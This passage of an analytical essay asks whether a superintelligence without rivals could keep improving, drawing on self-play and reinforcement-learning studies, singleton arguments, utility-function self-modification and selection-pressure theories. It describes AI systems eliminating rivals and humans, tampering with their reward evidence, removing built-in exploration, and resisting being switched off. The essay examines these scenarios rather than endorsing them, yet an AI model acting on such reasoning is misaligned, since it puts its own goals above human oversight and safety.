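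The warriors' skill was broad only within Core War, the one thing they can do. The language model that wrote them did not become more able, because its parameters never changed. As the rounds went on, warriors from separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour, though not in code, and changed more slowly. If anything, this resembles convergence toward one good general strategy more than open-ended growth.

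### Whether the training adds any ability

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by rewarding its answers at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute that followed. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little under random rewards or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

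Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that the training algorithm limits how far each update can go, and that this limit also strengthens habits the model already has, including a code-like style of reasoning that suits maths. The second is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The third is that strong models benefit whatever their family, and some models other than Qwen have gained.

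*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters too. Researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of text and assigned rewards at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the paper attributes the improvement to ability the model already had, which the instruction drew out.

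This is a serious problem for the experiments with games. If rewards decided by a coin toss can raise a maths score by 21 points, rewards for winning at noughts and crosses may raise it for reasons unrelated to winning. Qwen models made most of the largest gains, while Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2.0 points in SPIRAL and 3.2 in Absolute Zero.

This objection has good replies. When Liu and colleagues trained models against random opponents, the rewards were nearly random and the models got worse. OctoThinker, a Llama model with further training, gained 8.0 points from self-play. The objection also largely doesn't affect Li and colleagues' comparison, because a model that had seen the exam would have had the same advantage whether it trained on games or on ordinary problems. The objection weakens claims about transfer more than claims about the difference between competitive and non-competitive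 training, which was already small.

A broader doubt applies to all reinforcement learning, meaning training by reward. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on average once in 50 tries will almost certainly (99.4%) succeed at least once in 256. If training raises its success rate per try from 2% to 80%, the gain looks large on an exam that allows one try, even though the model could already find the answer. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one try, but with many tries the untrained models caught up or overtook them. Li and colleagues measured success on a single try, so their scores can't show whether a model gained a new ability or became more reliable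 at an old one.

Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that the training in such studies was too short. A group at Nvidia, also in 2025, trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved problems the starting model had failed on every attempt. AlphaGo Zero is further evidence for their view. It started with random moves, which could in principle make up a brilliant game of Go, but nobody would say the program could already play that well, so training that makes a rare enough answer reliable amounts to teaching it.

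Rivals would not be necessary under either side's view of whether reward creates new abilities in a model or only brings out existing ones. If it only brings out existing ones, competition can't support open-ended growth, because there will eventually be none left to bring out. The evidence that reward can create new abilities includes training without opponents.

### Progress without opponents

Every language model discussed here gained most of its knowledge before it played an opponent. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. Nothing in this process adapts to the model or gains from its mistakes. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.5 on Li and colleagues' benchmarks before it trained on any of their games, and the games could only teach it through words it had already learned.

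A defender of premise 1 can reply that many of the people who wrote the training text were arguing, competing for readers or trying to prove a colleague wrong. That is true, so rivalry between humans may have contributed to what models know, though the same text also includes recipes, love letters and proofs by mathematicians who worked alone. In any case, a model can learn from a record of human rivalry without competing against the people who produced it, as AlphaStar did with recordings of human games.

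Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zhao and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 as one of the first systems to use this approach at scale, and DeepSeek's R1 as the first model with freely available parameters to match or surpass o1. The developer gives the model a problem, the model tries many solutions, and training strengthens the ones that reach the right answer. Some versions score each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem. This creates something like selection pressure among the attempts, but no opponent makes the problem harder in response. Someone has to supply harder problems, which Leibo and colleagues thought would take too much labour. This is why researchers are interested in self-play. GameSmith shows that language models can now do part of the work of supplying problems.

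More computation helps with or without an opponent. Zhao and colleagues found that their method raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters by 5.7 points and that of a model with 14 billion by 13.2. But Li and colleagues cite recent studies in which adding environments improved general ability more reliably than adding computation on a fixed set of environments.

AI systems have also begun to contribute to research. Kumar and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and a test keeps the better versions. It has found improvements in scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication. This process puts the programs under selection pressure, but the test doesn't change to defeat them. Kumar and colleagues see this as a weakness of most such systems. Their results in Core War give that view some support, but AlphaEvolve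 still made real discoveries with a fixed test.

The models trained in the game and proposer experiments had only 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and competition may matter more at larger scales. The biggest developers don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much self-play contributed to their latest systems. The published results show that models can gain a great deal of general ability without rivals, which is evidence against the idea that rivals are necessary at every stage. They don't show that such growth could continue without limit.

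### Competition between companies

People sometimes defend premise 1 by pointing out that AI has advanced fastest while several companies were racing to lead it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Without a competitor, Google might well have waited.

But the companies were the rivals. Google's managers, rather than Bard, learned from ChatGPT's success, and they changed what they built and when they released it. The result of training depends on the data, the algorithm and the amount of computation, so a company with no competitors would get the same model by running the same program on the same data.

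Rivalry between developers still affects how able AI systems become, because it influences how much companies spend, whom they hire and which methods they copy. Customers also abandon weaker products, which puts selection pressure on designs. Both effects act on the people who decide how to train a model. The evidence about monopolies is relevant here, because a developer without competitors may have less reason to pay for the next improvement. A superintelligence that chose its own training would also need a reason to keep spending, but not necessarily a rival.

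Models sometimes learn directly from another company's model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the teacher model came from Alibaba, and two of the models that learned from it came from Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Both ended with higher average scores than they started with, but they improved by learning from Alibaba's model rather than by competing against it.

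## Whether a mind without rivals could keep improving

In the experiments with games and language models, most opponents were copies of the learner, and many gains came without an opponent. A superintelligence that had eliminated every other agent could use the same methods. According to premise 3 of the hopeful argument, these methods would improve it less than independent rivals would.

Rivals help a learner by keeping its problems hard as it improves, exposing its mistakes, and trying things it would not have thought of. A mind without rivals would have to get all three benefits elsewhere, though not necessarily from a single source.

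### What could take the place of rivals

| Substitute | What it supplies | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | An opponent that is always of the right strength | Variety, and the ability to notice mistakes that the original also makes |
| Earlier versions | A check that new skills have not displaced old ones | Difficulty, since the current version has usually overtaken them |
| Simulated opponents | Variety, and a deliberate search for weaknesses | Any surprise that the simulation does not allow for |
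| Internal markets, where sub-agents bet computing time on competing ideas | Variety, and a penalty for being wrong | A way to settle bets on questions that no measurement can answer |
| Internal debates | Error detection, where a flaw is easier to point out than to avoid | Independence, since both sides may share an assumption and never question it |
| Unsolved problems of science, engineering and survival | Difficulty, and tests that no part of the system can rig | A search for hidden weaknesses |

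The unsolved problems would already exist, and working on them would give a superintelligence reliable feedback. If a bridge falls down, its designer learns that the design failed, and no internal judge could have hidden that. But nature doesn't search for weaknesses, so a flaw may go unnoticed until the conditions that expose it happen to occur. The Go program KataGo had a weakness for years before researchers found it by training another program to play against KataGo.

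But that kind of weakness matters most when somebody is trying to exploit it. A superintelligence with no enemies could survive with many flaws that would be fatal in a war. Mistakes about the physical world would still hurt it, but experiments are a good way to find them.

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes the most optimistic case for a mind improving on its own. He argues that an agent in a closed system, which gets no new information from the world, can master any ability if it has feedback that tracks the ability, broad enough experience, and enough memory and computation.

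His example is an agent trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem connected with prime numbers. The system contains a program that checks proofs, a list of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list for lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove larger ones. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a listed statement, and it can add its own lemmas. As it collects more useful lemmas, it can prove harder theorems, and it might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis without ever needing an opponent.

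Schaul acknowledges that mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. Most questions can't be checked this way, and an agent that learns to please a faulty judge drifts away from the real aim. Schaul therefore proposes many small games, such as debates and negotiations, each with its own score, and a further judge that drops games that prove harmful. He compares the system to a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for millennia, and he suspects they would achieve more than one person talking to himself for as long. If he is right, a lone mind would benefit from dividing itself into many, but it could still improve without outsiders.

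Schaul concedes that nobody has yet found a way to make a closed system keep improving. But a superintelligence would be better placed than the closed system he describes, because it could run experiments.

### Shared blind spots and repeated questions

The most serious weakness of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a superintelligence asks $m$ copies of itself to look for a flaw in a plan. If no copy can see a share $c$ of all flaws, and each copy has a chance $q$ of missing any other flaw, the chance that they all miss it is

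$$c+(1-c)\,q^m$$

If three copies each miss one flaw in ten and share no blind spots ($c=0$), together they would miss only one in a thousand. If every copy is blind to the same 5% of flaws ($c=0.05$), the three together would miss about 5%, and a million copies would do hardly any better.

Conversation between the copies may not help. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites evidence that debate improves language models' answers to set problems, but also that groups of models develop shared biases and that frequent communication can make them settle on a scientific idea too early. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that a language model's long conversations with itself drift into similar states whatever the topic.

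A system that sets its own problems can also run out of new ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero, in which a Challenger writes questions for a Solver, for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how badly it predicted the next round's. If $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average error and $\mathcal D_t$ is the text from round $t$, the new information in that round is

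$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1})$$

When the small model fits the earlier text perfectly, this equals

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\Vert\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the probability distribution of the text in round $t$. The first term measures how far the new text departs from the old, and the other two measure how much more varied it is.

The new information fell to zero in round 3. The Solver's accuracy on maths problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Wang and colleagues propose giving more weight to unfamiliar material and stopping training once the new information has stayed low for two rounds. Stopping in time avoids most of the decline but doesn't produce open-ended growth. The measure would also count random text as new information, since no model can predict it. The same problem arises in Hughes and colleagues' example of a television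 when somebody keeps switching it to new kinds of static.

*R-Diverse* describes two kinds of hidden repetition. Questions can differ in wording but exercise the same skills, and a batch can look varied in itself but repeat earlier ones. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trained models to use software tools, reports that gains from self-play often level off once the two roles reach a balance, at about the limit of the model's knowledge.

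A superintelligence can't list the attacks it hasn't thought of, but it can search for them in simulation, because a search can find moves that its designer did not foresee. In the hide-and-seek simulation, for example, the seekers learned to surf on boxes, which the engineers who built it did not expect. But a search can find only moves that the simulation permits, so a simulated opponent can't exploit a law of physics that the simulation leaves out.

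### Variation and outside information

A superintelligence could make its internal rivals less alike by training them on different data, giving them different goals, and keeping them apart until each had reached its own conclusions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* mentions systems in which separate groups of models judge one another's work, so that no model relies only on its own judgement. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's answers became less varied during self-play, but stayed more varied when the part that sets the problems did not learn. Setting more varied problems might help further.

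Variation helps only if it affects whatever causes the blind spot. Go programs with a different type of neural network still lost to the ring attack, perhaps because they too had learned from self-play. A superintelligence that did not know the cause would have to vary many things at once and hope that one of them was the cause.

A mind without outside rivals could also give its internal rivals information that the part being trained lacks. In *SCOPE* (2026), the model that sets the tasks and the model that judges the answers can both read a document, while the Solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. This gives the Solver something to learn even though all the roles belong to one system. As the Solver improves, the task-setter has to find new gaps in the Solver's knowledge. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information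 Gain* adds that the learner's capacity must grow too, since a model of fixed size can learn only a limited amount.

A mind could get such information from independent rivals, but also from documents, telescopes and laboratories. The evidence supports the claim that a mind needs information from outside itself better than it supports premise 3, that this information must come from a rival.

### Internal rivals that become real ones

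An opponent good enough to expose a superintelligence's weaknesses may also be good enough to exploit them. Palladium's essay on singletons describes a hypothetical AI whose data centres in the eastern and western United States end up in an armed dispute. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that could threaten it. Strong internal rivals would be one such technology.

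The usual reply is that a superintelligence could limit what an internal rival controls by running it on an isolated computer, giving it a single task, erasing its memory afterwards and never letting it change its own code. A rival can also be useful without being strong overall. The program that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, and AlphaStar's exploiters only had to find weaknesses in particular opponents.

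These limits also make an opponent less useful. An opponent that can only play Go will not find a flaw in a plan for governing a planet. To test such a plan, it has to understand power and deception, and if it is tightly confined, it may never produce the surprises that would have made it worth having.

The danger posed by confined copies is a poor reason for a superintelligence to keep independent rivals instead. Rivals can do the same damage, and the superintelligence has less control over what they know, own and build. If it considered a confined copy too dangerous, it would hardly prefer an unconfined rival of equal ability. It might prefer much weaker rivals, but they might be too weak to teach it anything.

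### Menezes's sliding-block example

Menezes's argument that a designed superintelligence would become inert gives a different reason to expect a lone mind to stop improving. In his puzzle, a three-by-three grid holds eight numbered tiles and one empty space that a neighbouring tile can slide into. After $n$ moves, the program gives a position $S$ the score

$$u(S)=\begin{cases}100-n & \text{if the tiles are in order}\\ -n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

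The best ordinary plan takes two moves and scores 98. Replacing $u$ with $u'(S)=\infty$ gives every position an infinite score, so Menezes concludes that this replacement is always the best choice.

Human designers might try to stop a superintelligence from changing its utility function. Menezes replies that a superintelligence could, by definition, get past any protection they devised. He also thinks strong protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because until it finds a way to rewrite its utility function, it keeps acting on the world and may have time to start an evolutionary process whose products care above all about persisting.

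### Why an agent might reject the rewrite

Whether the rewrite is the best choice depends on which function the program uses to compare its options.

| Plan | Score by the original function | Score by the function in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle in two moves | 98 | 98 |
| Rewrite the function and leave the tiles alone | −1 | ∞ |

If the program scores both plans with its current function, solving the puzzle gets 98 and the rewrite gets −1, because it counts as one move, so the program solves the puzzle. The infinite score doesn't affect the choice, because the current function rewards ordered tiles and the rewrite would leave them in disorder. Similarly, a mother would refuse a pill that left her perfectly content whether or not her children had eaten.

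Bostrom argues that intelligent agents will usually protect their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still has it. They may still change their subgoals when they learn something new.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, so their proof doesn't rely on the locks that Menezes dismisses. Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at time $t$, let $h_k$ be everything that has happened up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Two kinds of agent then value the future as follows:

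$$V_{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right],\qquad V_{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It gets the highest total by switching to a function that always gives the top score, so it makes the rewrite Menezes predicts. A realistic agent judges the whole future by its current function and accounts for how a rewrite would change its later behavior.

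Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A hedonistic player types the command. A realistic player refuses, because its future self would no longer care about winning and would play worse. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent will not rewrite its goals, but that proof assumes the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even without that assumption.

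Some agents escape the objection:

- Hedonistic agents want to make the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues warn that an AI built to maximise its reward at each step may have this incentive.
- Ignorant agents, as Everitt and colleagues call them, predict the future as if a rewrite would not affect their behaviour. They are indifferent to rewriting themselves and may do it by accident.
- Some agents leave their goals alone but tamper with the evidence. A realistic chess player whose goal is a high reward might alter the chess program so that it reports victories. The theorem doesn't rule this out.
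- Bostrom lists further agents with a reason to change their goals. An agent may need others to trust it, or others may care what it wants. It may wish to become a different kind of agent. It may also drop part of a goal that takes up more storage than it is worth.

Bostrom's first two reasons for a mind to change its goals depend on other agents, so a mind that had eliminated them would have fewer such reasons than most.

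An agent that makes the rewrite doesn't necessarily become inert, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep enjoying its score, and would be hard to stop. It might stop playing chess and still destroy anyone who could switch it off.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well on their original goals, since they are defined as maximising those goals. The theorem doesn't show that engineers will build realistic agents, and it assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do.

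Everitt and colleagues also mention a less dramatic way to stagnate. Agents often need to explore more than seems worthwhile at the time, or they may get stuck with mistaken beliefs about the world. Engineers can build in extra exploration, but a realistic agent may remove it because it estimates that the exploration lowers its expected utility. This is a better reason than Menezes's to expect a lone mind to stop improving, because it applies even to an agent that keeps its goals. A rival could correct such an agent by exploiting its mistake, but so could an unexpected failure in an experiment, if the agent still ran the experiment.

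### The case for an ecology of minds

Long before the current arguments about language models, some writers on superintelligence preferred a world of many competing minds to a singleton. In an early discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one commenter objected that a singleton would organize intelligence like a machine, with every part under one control and serving one purpose. He argued that ecosystems and economies work best with a variety of competing agents, some randomness and no central control. He said that no agent can efficiently hold all the available information, so different agents will reach different conclusions. He also pointed out that a search often does better from many random starting points, because a search from only one may find just the best solution nearby.

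The point about searching is true, but a single computer can run a search from a thousand random starting points and keep the best result. The attempts need to differ, and something has to select among them, but they don't have to be independent agents. Similarly, a singleton could contain something like an ecosystem or an economy and remain a singleton as long as it kept the final say, much as a government can allow markets while keeping control of the army.

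Palladium's *god hates singletons* argues that such control would not last. It says some questions can be settled only by building whole systems and comparing them, for instance an industry based on large machines and another based on self-copying nanotechnology. Each system needs resources and a part of the mind to run it, and those parts then compete. The essay argues that they would compete even if they agreed on ultimate values, because their practical interests would still conflict. It also cites the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who searched without success for about twenty years for designs that would provably keep their values and cooperate with their own copies. The essay connects their failure with theorems by Gödel and others about what formal systems cannot prove about themselves.

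Those theorems limit what a system can prove, but a system can remain unified without proving that it will. Engineers keep thousands of computers working together without such a proof. Palladium's evidence about conflicting interests comes mainly from human institutions, whose members have careers and families of their own. Two copies of an AI that wanted only for more digits of pi to be calculated wouldn't care which of them did it. They might still disagree about methods, especially if they had different information, but they would have less reason to fight over who was in charge.

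If Palladium is right, a superintelligence that killed every outsider would soon have rivals again, formed from parts of itself. That would support the idea that rivalry can't be abolished, but it would also remove the reason to spare humans, since the new rivals would be at least as capable. Palladium predicts human extinction if artificial general intelligence works.

### Whether a sole ruler would still be under pressure

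*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* led to a dispute on LessWrong in April and May 2026. The paper concedes that the strongest objection to the view that selection favours intelligence is a singleton, a single dominant agent without rivals. An AI with a trivial goal would only have to win once, and could then keep everyone else weak without becoming any wiser. The paper replies that the AI would still need intelligence to deal with repairs, new threats and its own descendants after its last rival had gone.

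A reader asked whether being a singleton might not be so hard. He observed that the largest organisations on Earth have come to control a growing share of its resources, and that a stable singleton might exist before anyone settled other star systems. It would then expand into places that were all rather alike. The author answered that even if singletons are possible, they still face pressure to grow in intelligence. Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire each had a single highest authority within their own domains, and all of them declined. The author thinks a sole ruler either keeps growing in intelligence or breaks into parts that compete with one another.

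The historical examples are weak evidence because all of these empires had rivals. Britain's included France, Germany and the United States, so we can't infer from its decline what happens to a ruler with none. The choice between growth and collapse also leaves out a ruler that becomes good enough at its job and stays at that level. Repairing machines and correcting copying errors may be routine once a mind knows how to do them.

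Distance is a better example for the author's argument. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a ruler on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply to an order sent there. Its distant agents would have to make decisions without it, and the delays would grow as it expanded. Those agents would become rivals if they developed goals of their own, and even loyal agents would be hard to coordinate.

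Whether or not the author's reply succeeds, it doesn't help the hopeful argument. If repair, physics and distance can keep a sole ruler's intelligence growing, then challenge is enough, growth doesn't need rivals, and premise 1 is false. If the pressure comes instead from the ruler's own descendants, growth may need rivals, but the ruler will get them without sparing anyone.

Challenges may not last for ever, either. Another commenter pointed out that thinking uses energy, so selection also works against being cleverer than necessary. Once a civilisation has discovered every technology that physics allows, simple self-copying probes might do better than highly intelligent minds. Others replied that intelligence has so far gained more energy than it uses, since humans control more energy than any other animal. Both could be right about different periods, because intelligence may bring large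 benefits until the useful discoveries run out. Unproved theorems would remain, but a mind that only wanted to keep its machines running would have no reason to prove them.

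## Whether a superintelligence would want its intelligence to keep growing

A mind that could keep improving would still need a reason to do so. Premise 2 of the hopeful argument is that a superintelligence would have one. Bostrom thinks it would want more intelligence as a means to its other goals, while Land thinks intelligence would become its final goal. These two versions have different consequences for rivals.

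### When more intelligence costs more than it brings

Suppose an agent has a single goal, which is worth 100 to it. With intelligence $I$ it succeeds with probability $1-e^{-I}$, so each further unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk of failure. Each unit also costs 1, in energy or materials that the agent could have used for something else. Its net payoff is

$$V(I)=100\,(1-e^{-I})-I$$

More intelligence raises the agent's net payoff only while the benefit of each additional unit, $100e^{-I}$, exceeds the 1 subtracted for it. The agent therefore stops at $I=\ln 100$, or about 4.6, where it succeeds 99% of the time and has a net payoff of about 94.4.

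If we add a rival of strength 3, which cancels the agent's first three units of intelligence, the chance of success becomes $1-e^{-(I-3)}$ and the agent stops at about 7.6. It still succeeds 99% of the time, but it needs 3 more units of intelligence to do so, which lowers its payoff to about 91.4. The rival has made the agent more intelligent but worse off. The agent would eliminate the rival if doing so lowered its payoff by less than 3.

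A rival that keeps improving has the same effect on a larger scale. The agent is like a tree that grows taller to outdo its neighbours and gets no more sunlight for it. Against a rival of strength $R$, the agent stops at an intelligence of $R+4.6$ and ends with a payoff of $94.4-R$. When the rival's strength reaches 94, the agent needs an intelligence of about 99 to compete, over twenty times what it needed alone, and its payoff is 0.4. Against anything stronger, it would do better to give up.

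### Goals that remove the stopping point

Making the goal more important raises the stopping point only slowly. If success were worth a million instead of 100, the agent would stop at 13.8, only three times as high, because the risk of failure shrinks so quickly as intelligence grows. The agent would have no stopping point only if it had a different kind of goal.

| What the agent wants | Net payoff | Where it stops |
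|---|---|---|
| One success worth 100 | $100(1-e^{-I})-I$ | 4.6 |
| One success worth 1,000,000 | $1{,}000{,}000(1-e^{-I})-I$ | 13.8 |
| One success worth 100, and intelligence for its own sake at 0.5 a unit | $100(1-e^{-I})+0.5I-I$ | 5.3 |
| One success worth 100, and intelligence for its own sake at 2 a unit | $100(1-e^{-I})+2I-I$ | Never |
| As much of some product as possible, when each unit of intelligence yields 2 more | $2I-I$ | Never |
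| The highest possible chance of success, whatever it costs | $1-e^{-I}$ | Never |

The last row may describe an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. It could finish the count and still be unsure that the count was right. If it has no other use for its resources, it might keep getting smarter to check again.

An endless goal gives an agent a reason to keep becoming more intelligent only while greater intelligence lets it produce more. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible will always have a use for more computers. But once it has the best algorithm and the best chips that physics allows, further insight won't yield more digits, so it will put its remaining resources into calculating.

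An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake may also stop increasing it. If it values each unit at 0.5, it stops only slightly later than it otherwise would, because it would have to give up more than that to gain another unit.

None of these agents gains anything from the rival so far. The ones that never stop would have kept growing without it. A rival becomes valuable only if premise 1 is also true, so that growth without one reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 5 without a rival and 50 with one of strength 3. The agent that values intelligence at 2 a unit ends with about 104 alone and 150 with the rival, so it has a good reason to keep the rival unless the rival is dangerous in other ways. The agent that wants only one success, worth 100, would have stopped at 4.6, so the ceiling doesn't affect it and the rival still leaves it 3 worse off.

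The hopeful argument therefore works only if the agent has an endless use for intelligence or strongly wants it for its own sake. Bostrom's claim that intelligence is useful for almost any goal is not enough to establish either condition.

### Land's claim that means become ends

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed basic AI drives, including efficiency and creativity, that are much like Bostrom's instrumental goals. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, considers the case for such drives irrefutable but finds Land's next step more audacious. Land holds that these drives are the only real purposes: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental ..." On this view, every terminal value, or final goal, began as a means to something else and grew out of proportion.

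The history of life supports the claim that means can become ends. Hunger evolved because animals that ate lived long enough to breed, and people now enjoy food for its own sake, including food that is bad for them. But the same process has also given people a love of sugar, gossip and music, and this history doesn't support the further claim that one end, intelligence, will displace the others.

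Land's second argument changes a well-known thought experiment. In the original, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he can foresee what he would do after taking it. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he could predict only by taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means placing something above thinking, and that nobody can defend that choice without relying on thought.

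This argument moves too quickly from trusting reason to wanting an unlimited amount of it. A shopkeeper can use a calculator to work out that a better calculator is not worth the price without contradicting herself. Gandhi can likewise think as well as he can and conclude that the risk to his values is too great.

### The selection argument

Even if no mind has to want more intelligence, minds that do want it might outcompete those that don't. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues from this possibility. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that a superintelligence need not share human morality, but denies that a mind which keeps improving itself is likely to stay bound to a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training. The argument has five premises.

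1. Superintelligences will arise among agents that compete with each other and modify themselves in complicated environments.
2. Agents frame their goals in their own concepts, and these concepts change as they become more intelligent.
3. An agent with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, therefore has to keep translating it into new concepts. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Both use up resources.
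4. Intelligence is useful in every environment, whereas a claw or a shell is useful only in some.
5. Agents that pursue intelligence directly escape these costs, so they outcompete the others.

The winners would then be agents for which intelligence is the final goal.

The second and third premises are plausible, but nobody knows how large the burden is. To a mind that thinks in terms of particles and fields, "paperclip" is a rough human label for some pieces of bent wire. Physicists have much the same difficulty with "chair", but it doesn't stop them from recognizing and using chairs. According to the essay, translating between such labels and physics is easy at human scale but is likely to matter when agents compete for everything within reach.

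A small disadvantage could decide a long enough contest. Suppose two agents begin with equal shares of a fixed stock of resources, and the one that cares about intelligence gains a thousandth on the paperclip-maker in every round. After $n$ rounds, it has $1.001^n$ times as much as the paperclip-maker, which is 1.1 times as much after 100 rounds, 2.7 times after 1,000, and nearly 22,000 times after 10,000. But if a paperclip-maker wins outright in the first hundred rounds, perhaps because it started with better hardware, the disadvantage will have made little difference.

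The essay offers humans as weak evidence that goals may become broader and more abstract as minds grow. Evolution gave people urges to explore the next valley and to impress each other, and these have led to maps of the early universe, category theory and chess. But few people make getting smarter their chief aim in life, and many chess players would rather win than understand the game.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also lists results that would count against its view. One would be increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets while their concepts change a great deal. Another would be agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence. One reader thought the view sounded right but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

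### Values that change without converging

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor disagrees with both Land and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky defines the strong form as the claim that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The opposite view, which Taylor calls diagonal, is that agents' final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents value the same thing.

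One of Taylor's reasons is the change in concepts, which the 2026 essay also relies on. Another is that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how much of it comes from beliefs and how much from values. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella will make the same choice if they double the odds they give to rain and halve the importance of everything that happens when it rains. Since beliefs change as an agent learns, Taylor suspects that values do too. This argument is weaker than the first, because it shows only that an observer may be unable to separate beliefs from values, which could be true even of an agent whose goal never changes.

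Taylor's third reason comes from logical induction, a mathematical model of reasoning with limited computing power. Programs bet in a market on whether mathematical statements are true, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. The market keeps adjusting its prices for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved so that they fit its other prices, but two markets can end with different prices for the same statement. Taylor thinks values might behave similarly, with reflection making them more consistent but leaving more than one possible outcome.

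She guesses that values lie only about three degrees from diagonal, although she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. Obliqueness is a mixed result for premise 2 because a growing AI might come to value intelligence for its own sake, but an AI that began by valuing it might equally drift towards something else.

### What selection can and cannot distinguish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses a selection argument to reach a different conclusion. Natural selection requires variation among individuals, some resemblance between successive generations, and differences in how fast the variants spread. He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Generations of AI systems could also pass in minutes.

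He expects the result to be selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will sometimes do better. Companies under pressure from competitors will adopt AIs like the second. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, others can build systems that outcompete the altruistic ones.

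Hendrycks says that an AI can be selfish without intending to be. A male lion that kills another male's cubs isn't trying to spread his genes, and an AI that takes over a worker's job may have no desire to do so. Selection acts on what agents do, which makes it hard to infer their final goals from it.

The Price equation, a general description of evolution that Hendrycks cites, makes the problem precise. If agent $i$ leaves $w_i$ copies and has an amount $z_i$ of some trait, the average amount of the trait changes by

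$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,z_i)+\mathbb{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes between an agent and its own copies, such as changes the agent makes deliberately.

Suppose five AIs want intelligence for its own sake ($z=1$) and five want it as a means ($z=0$). If the first five leave three copies each and the others leave one, the covariance between $z$ and the number of copies is 0.5, and the average number of copies is 2. The share that wants intelligence for its own sake therefore rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from a half to three-quarters. If all ten behave alike and leave two copies each, the covariance is zero and the share stays at a half, however long the process runs.

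So the selection argument fails against any agent that pursues intelligence as a means and does it equally well. A paperclip-maker could decide at every stage to become more intelligent first and start on the paperclips only when the universe was running down. One defender of Land in the LessWrong discussion called this an edge case and doubted that real minds separate means from ends so neatly. The essay replies that selection also tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises. That may be right, but it again depends on how much treating intelligence as a means holds an agent back, which is unknown.

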